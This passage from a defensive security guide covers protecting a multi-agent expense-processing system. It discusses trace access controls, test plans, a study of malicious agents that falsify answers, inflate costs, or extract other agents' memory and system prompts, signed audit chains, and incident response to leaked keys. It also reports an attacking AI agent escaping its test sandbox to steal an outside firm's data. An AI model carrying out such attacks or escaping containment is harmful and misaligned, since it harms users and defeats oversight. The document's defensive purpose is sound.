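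A gateway in front of the page should also check the login, so that a mistake in the page's own code does not expose it. A small program outside the company's network can request the page every hour without logging in and raise an alarm if it receives anything except a refusal. This check would have cut METR's exposure from several days to about an hour, but only if METR had known that the dashboard existed. Defenders can also search the certificate lists that METR's attacker probably used. The expense company can watch them for new sites under its own domain, but it would miss a site that an employee set up under another domain.

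### Separating public pages, internal records and commands

A public viewer should have its own database, containing only records that someone has approved for publication. In METR's case, the same query service could reach both public and unpublished transcripts, and a software rule was supposed to limit visitors to the public ones. With a separate database, a bug in that rule could expose only records that were already public.

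A separate public database can still expose sensitive records if they are mislabeled. METR's unpublished database contained sensitive outputs that did not belong there, and staff could make the same mistake when copying records to a public database. The copying program should therefore accept only records on an approved list and check which model and project each one came from. The public page should offer only a few fixed requests, such as "show transcript 52", because a general query language gives attackers many more ways to look for a vulnerability.

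A company should use separate applications for reading traces and commanding agents, each with its own address and login. Browsers restrict what a script on one site can do with another site's pages, so if hostile text in a trace runs as a script in the viewer, it can read traces but cannot press the buttons in the dashboard. For risky commands, such as rerunning a payment or changing an agent's instructions, the dashboard can require the engineer to touch a physical security key, which neither a script nor someone with a stolen session token can do.

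The viewer's own credential should permit only reading, so an attacker who takes over its server cannot change the records or send an order to the payment agent. A "rerun" button next to a failed step is convenient but removes this protection. The viewer can instead show a link to the step in the dashboard, where the engineer logs in separately.

Debugging tools that start programs need stronger isolation. The expense company can run them on a temporary virtual machine with made-up invoices and test credentials. If a website gets control of the tool, it controls a machine with nothing valuable on it. Limiting the tool to connections from the same computer is not enough by itself, because the attacks on MCP Inspector came through the developer's own browser.

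### Limiting rights by project

An attacker who steals an engineer's session can see whatever the engineer can see. In its February post, METR describes an evaluation platform where researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to use. The expense company can restrict access to its agents' traces in the same way. If it later has 40 projects and an engineer works on two of them, that engineer's stolen session exposes only those two.

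The server has to check these rights on every request, including search, export and query requests, which often reach the data by a different route from the main page. Hiding a project from the menu does not stop someone who types in a trace number. Even if a search displays only the number of matches, an engineer can use it to find out whether a certain account number appears in another project.

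Access rights are harder to assign in multi-agent systems because one trace covers several agents. An engineer who maintains the mail agent needs its spans from Monday's run but not the bank's answer to the payment agent. The company should therefore assign rights to individual spans and show engineers only the name, time and status of spans they aren't allowed to read. This makes some errors harder to diagnose, so an engineer who needs to see the whole run can request access to that trace for a day.

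### Logging who reads what

Without records of the attackers' requests, METR could not have judged whether they had read sensitive transcripts. A log of reads lets the expense company make the same judgement about its own traces. For each read, the log should contain the user, session, network address, time, trace number and fields displayed. For searches and exports, it should also contain the query and the number of records returned. It should not contain the displayed text, because that would make it a second copy of the traces. Search queries may contain account numbers, so they need masking before storage.

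The log should be kept on a system that lets the trace viewer add entries but not edit or delete them, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. It should also include refused requests, because repeated attempts to open other projects' traces may be the first sign of an attack.

The company can also use the log to stop an attack in progress. Suppose an engineer normally opens 20 traces a day, and the viewer locks any session that opens more than 100 in an hour. A thief who copies ten traces a second reaches that limit after ten seconds, with 100 traces copied instead of 3,000. An engineer who has a good reason to read more can ask a colleague to raise the limit temporarily.

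A patient thief could stay below any such limit, and a limit that often locks out engineers will soon be switched off. METR had a related problem with too many false alarms, and has worked to reduce them and to monitor more systems. The expense company should start with a few alerts that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as a session that moves to another country or an export by someone who has never made one.

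## Testing the controls and responding to a leak

A control can fail without visible signs, as the login on METR's agent dashboard did. So the expense company should regularly attack its own system and decide in advance how it will respond to a stolen credential.

### A test plan with pass conditions

The company should run the tests on a copy of the system with a simulated bank and made-up invoices. Each test begins with a request that should succeed, and then the tester changes one thing. Without that first request, a crashed server would pass most of the tests because it refuses everything.

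| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Replay a signed payment order | The simulated bank records exactly one transfer |
| Use a token at the wrong service | The service refuses it, and no tool runs |
| Use a token from the wrong machine | The service refuses it there but still accepts it from the mail agent |
| Replace a sub-agent's output with an attacker's calls | Only calls on a list written beforehand succeed |
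| Plant marked false secrets and search every log | No marker appears outside the places approved for it |
| Disable the login service | Every page and service refuses new visitors, and existing sessions end on time |

For the replay test, the tester resends a recorded order within its two minutes of validity, first to the same copy of the payment agent, then to a second copy, and then to the first copy after a restart. If the software keeps used nonces only in working memory, it loses them when it restarts and may pay twice.

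In the wrong-service test, only the token's audience should be wrong. If the tester sends the mail agent's `invoices:read` token to the bank server, the server may refuse it because of its scope and never check the audience. The login service should therefore issue a test token that permits payments but names the mailbox as its audience.

For the machine test, the tester copies the token but not the private key. If the service accepts the copy, it is treating the token as a bearer token. The tester should also try to copy the key, because a thief with both can use the token anywhere. Keeping the key in a security chip can prevent it from being copied.

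In the fourth test, a script replaces the model, as in Muruaga's inserted-call evaluation. The script tries to pay an unknown account, pay one invoice twice, change a supplier's account number, email a file to an outsider and edit the gateway's rules. Every agent, including the orchestrator, needs its own run. No rule will stop every harmful call, so the company should write down beforehand which ones it is willing to let through and how much money it could lose through them.

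The tester plants a different fake secret in each place where a real one could appear, such as an email, a request header, an error message from the bank, an environment variable and a streamed answer. Some should look like a known provider's keys and others like ordinary passwords, which scanners often miss. After one successful run and one failed run, the tester searches the traces, error reports, spending logs, backups, any outside tracing service and the data that the trace page sends to the browser. The search should include encoded forms of each secret and streamed pieces joined together. Because each secret is different, a match shows which path it took. The tester also writes one marker directly into a log to check that the search works.

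The login test covers three failures: the login service does not answer, it returns an error, or its address is missing from the settings. In each case, the tester tries to use the trace page, the dashboard, the export function and every MCP server without a valid login. Agents with ten-minute tokens should lose access within ten minutes because they cannot renew their tokens.

These tests use fixed scripts. An attacking agent might find weaknesses that no script covers, but it is harder to contain than a script. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a researcher's benchmark test with ARTEX, an open-source framework whose agents plan and carry out attacks largely on their own. The agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company uninvolved in the test.

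### Attacks by one malicious agent

After a wrong payment, the company needs to know which agent caused it. This is hardest in systems without an orchestrator, where no agent oversees the whole task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, a November study by Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), examines such systems. Each agent does the part of a task it can and chooses another agent for the rest, and different organizations may run the agents.

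The team tested AgentNet, an existing system of this kind, with four agents running on either GPT-6.1 Sol or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a dataset that divides the facts needed for each answer among the agents so none can solve a task alone. The team ran 20 tasks five times for each attack and made one randomly chosen agent malicious in each run.

| Goal | What the malicious agent does | Effect with GPT-6.1 Sol |
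|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Returns a false answer | 100% of tasks fail |
| | Tells another agent to return a false answer | 86% fail |
| | Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% fail |
| | Rewrites the user's task | 100% fail |
| | Alters the list of completed work | 43% fail |
| Higher cost | Always delegates to the least capable agent | 3.7 times the input tokens |
| | Keeps delegating the task and asking for it back | 3.5 times |
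| | Pads the task with long text | 7.7 times |
| | Declares itself coordinator | 5.8 times |
| Stolen data | Asks one agent for its stored past tasks | 94% extracted |
| | Asks every agent for them | 93% extracted |
| | Asks which model an agent uses | 66% match with the true name |
| | Asks for an agent's system prompt | 1% extracted |

The failure rates cover only tasks that the system had solved without an attacker, and only runs in which the malicious agent received the task. In the false-answer attack, the malicious agent received the task in 71% of runs, so the attack would cause about 71% of solvable tasks to fail. The 94% figure measures how closely the stolen text matched past tasks that the victim's software had retrieved as relevant. Those tasks may be a small part of its memory.

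Qwen3.8-27B revealed less of its stored tasks (55%) because it refused more often, but it also revealed about a third of its system prompts. It had the longest delay, 3.2 times the normal running time, when the malicious agent declared itself coordinator. Without an attacker, Qwen solved 38% of the tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91%.

### A signed record of every step

Laws and colleagues' defence links signed messages into a chain. The user signs the task together with a deadline and a list of allowed agents. At step *i*, the agent creates a message and a signature:

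- *mᵢ* = (task number, time, *i*, deadline, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, allowed agents, H(*mᵢ*₋₁))
- *σᵢ* = Sign(sender's private key, H(*mᵢ*))

H is a hash function. As in the company's audit log, changing or removing an earlier step breaks the chain. The agent adds its message and signature to the record and sends the whole record to the next agent.

The receiving agent runs much the same checks as the payment agent does on a signed order, including the check for replays. It also verifies the links between steps, and confirms that both agents are on the user's list and that the task number, deadline and list match those the user signed. Agents have the option of checking just the latest signature, but the researchers recommend checking the whole record because this takes very little time compared with the model calls.

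When the task is over, an auditor repeats the cryptographic checks. If one agent has signed two different messages for the same step, that proves it is malicious, because an honest agent signs only one. If a signature check fails, either the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is making a false accusation, so the auditor blames both. If a task misses its deadline, the auditor blames the sender and intended receiver of the last recorded hand-over.

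An agent can also obey the protocol and still lie about its work. To find such agents, the auditor gives GPT-6.1 Sol a summary of each step and asks it to name the malicious agent. This check took about three seconds per task.

### How far to trust the auditor

The auditor's answer included the malicious agent in 98% of cases, averaged over the 13 attacks. For four of the attacks, the checks at each step detected the attack while the task was running but flagged two agents, one of them innocent. Precision, which counts such an answer as half right, averaged 83%. The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, where it named the right agent in 83% of cases.

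Its instructions made a large difference. On seven of the attacks, it found the malicious agent in 64% of cases with an earlier prompt that asked which agent had made a mistake, and in 96% with the team's own prompt, which described an attacker's possible goals.

The auditor would probably do worse in ordinary use. The prompt states that exactly one agent is malicious and tells the model to name one even if none stands out. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 9% of tasks with no attacker present, and an auditor investigating those failures would accuse an innocent agent. Laws and colleagues intend the auditor for cases where a user already suspects an attack, and they did not measure false alarms. The expense company should treat the auditor's answer as a lead and not suspend agents on that basis alone.

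The study also assumes that malicious agents do not collude. If the first and third agents in a chain colluded, the first could sign another version of its message, addressed directly to the third, and they could produce a record that omits the honest agent between them. The auditor could detect this by asking the omitted agent for its copy, but the language model would still identify only one of the two attackers.

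The record is also sensitive. Every agent receives all the earlier steps, so a malicious agent near the end of a chain can read the others' work without attacking them. The auditor also sends the work to a language model, which may belong to another company. Laws et al. do not discuss this risk. The expense company could record keyed hashes of the content instead of the content itself, as it does in its long-term audit log, and give the auditor the text only during an investigation.

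For the fraudulent invoice, the signed record would show that the false account number first appeared in the mail agent's report, but it would show that the number came from an email only if the mail agent had also recorded a hash of what it read.

### How quickly attackers use a leaked secret

In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November, an AI agent began pulling data from the victim's key store, Azure Key Vault, five minutes after it started searching GitHub for secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the correct version without human help.

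Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) adds that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, and the secret could have been public long before then.

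In a controlled test, GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted in configuration files, old versions and side branches. The agent had no dedicated secret scanner, but it found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated the repository. It started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials. One of the keys it found had been in only one saved version of the repository before being deleted. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

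Other attacks have taken longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a Microsoft 365 password-guessing campaign with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, in which the attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. US Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a secondary account, describes an attack at Barracuda that reached about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

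Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who used one stolen application identity to explore a company's cloud systems for about 15.5 hours, then used a second identity to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. The attacker deleted most of the targeted accounts, but resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of the attempts.

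If the expense company checks its logs every 15 minutes, a suspicious entry goes unseen for 7.5 minutes on average. By then an attack like the one on the key vault would already be taking data. Besides a fast response, the company therefore needs payment limits and deletion locks that work before anyone notices an intrusion.

### Signals that reveal an attack

Microsoft considers bursts of activity the most reliable sign of ARTEX. According to Help Net Security, its varied requests, rapid retries and sudden moves between stages of an attack stand out in logs. The UK's NCSC has similarly found that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that future ones may hide better. ARTEX also leaves some default text in its web requests, but attackers can change it.

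Speed is a weaker signal in the expense system because the company's own agents also send many requests and retry failed ones. The company should compare each agent's activity with its job. A single request that uses the mail agent's credential to list storage accounts or open a key vault is enough reason to investigate.

Login alarms may miss a stolen credential, because a thief with a valid secret signs in at the first attempt and never triggers an alarm for repeated failures. Checking the network address may not reveal the thief either. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who ran agents inside a victim's cloud system, where their requests came from legitimate addresses. New keys, accounts and administrator roles are better signs of theft, because the expense company's agents should never create them.

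**Honeytokens** are false credentials that trigger an alarm when someone uses them. They work even if the attacker is slow and careful. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*, a Japanese report on Microsoft's analysis, states that decoys including honeytokens reduced attack traffic and detected attacks precisely. The company can leave one honeytoken in a configuration file and another in an old version of its code. No agent should need them, so any use deserves immediate attention. However, an attacker who finds the real bank key first may never use a decoy.

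Spending limits can stop misuse even if nobody reads an alert. A hard limit of $400 a day would have capped the cost of the three-week misuse of METR's model key at $8,400. US Black Engineer reports that Amazon found an ARTEX campaign that used stolen AI keys to pay for its search for more keys. A spending limit could therefore also slow further attacks. It would not prevent the theft of invoices, since an attacker can copy thousands of them at almost no cost.

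### The response in order

Suppose a scanner finds the expense company's bank key in a public repository. The company should respond as follows:

1. **Revoke the key at the bank.** Deleting the file is not enough, because the key remains in the repository's history and still works. The company must also cancel any tokens that an attacker obtained with the key, including narrower tokens passed to other agents.
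2. **Stop the affected agents.** The login service refuses them new tokens, and the network blocks their connections. Their machines should stay intact for investigators.
3. **Rotate the credentials.** The company issues a new bank key and replaces every other secret that the attacker could have reached. The agents restart only after it has removed the cause of the leak.
4. **Preserve the records.** The company copies the traces, the access logs and the affected disks to restricted storage before routine deletion or a rebuild removes them.
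5. **Trace what the key reached.** Investigators list every action taken with it, then check what those actions gave the attacker.
6. **Notify those affected.** These may include the bank, suppliers, service providers and a data protection authority.

Some of these steps can overlap. One person can start copying logs while another revokes the key, and the company may have to warn the bank at once if money is moving. Revoking the key still comes first, because leaving it active for another five minutes to watch the attacker could do more harm than the evidence is worth.

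A credential stealer in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, shows why rotating secrets and revoking tokens are separate steps. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious versions appeared on 17 November. They collected stored secrets and tried to obtain new cloud tokens. The security company StepSecurity warned that replacing the stored secrets would not cancel tokens that a cloud service had already issued. Teams also had to review which identities could request more tokens.

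The stealer also ran every time Python started, even if no program used the framework. StepSecurity therefore advised isolating affected machines before running Python again, then rebuilding them from a clean copy. The stealer read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes, and OX Security, another company that examined it, recommended treating every secret reachable from an affected machine as compromised.

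An incomplete rotation can allow a second attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports researchers' findings that attackers used stolen Microsoft secrets in May 2026 and again a month later, when they compromised 73 repositories. Microsoft had apparently never replaced the secrets. Its public statement confirmed only that it had removed repositories while investigating possible malicious content. The removal also broke other organizations' automated workflows that depended on those repositories.

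The fifth step requires a log that connects each action to an identity. According to Microsoft, Key Vault logs include the time, the vault, the caller's network address and the identity. Investigators should look especially for keys, accounts and roles created during the exposure. @IT describes an attack in which the intruder added new credentials to an application and gave it the global administrator role. Revoking only the original secret would have left the intruder with access. If the attacker opened a vault, every secret in it counts as a new leak, and the response returns to step 1 for each.

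A notification should state which data the attacker reached, when, and what the recipient should do. The paper supplier, for example, may need to warn its other customers about false invoices. If the supplier can prevent a loss by acting now, the company should notify it before the investigation is complete, separating what it has confirmed from the logs from what it only suspects. Before any incident, the company should find out which legal reporting deadlines apply.

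### Which steps to automate

Waiting for a person to read a ticket will be too slow for an attack like the one on the key vault. Automating the response is safest where the company can easily undo a mistake.

| Action | Automate? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a short-lived token | Yes | The agent can request another after review |
| Suspend one agent | Yes | A person can quickly restore it |
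| Block spending above a limit | Yes | A named person can raise the limit |
| Copy logs and traces | Yes | Only investigators can read the copies |
| Revoke a long-lived key | After strong evidence | The company knows which programs need it |
| Issue and install a new key | After rehearsal | The affected machines are clean |
| Delete or rebuild a machine | No | Investigators first copy the disk |
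| Notify customers or authorities | No | A person checks the facts |

Use of a honeytoken, or an exact match between a published string and a live key, is strong evidence of a leak. An unusual burst of requests is weaker evidence, and might justify suspending one agent but not revoking the company's only bank key. If a burst were enough to revoke that key, an attacker could stop all payments just by triggering the alarm. Ordinary code should make these decisions rather than a language model, since logs can contain prompt injections.

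Before rotating a key, staff need to know which programs use it. If the credential proxy holds the bank key, they only have to replace it there. If developers have copied it into five configuration files, automatic rotation could leave several programs without access. The company should list these copies, and preferably remove them, before it automates rotation.

The company can rehearse the response by publishing a key that works only at the simulated bank. The test passes if the bank refuses the key within five minutes of publication, the affected agent stops, and the logs contain every request made with the key. Staff should also run the test at night, when nobody is watching the alerts.
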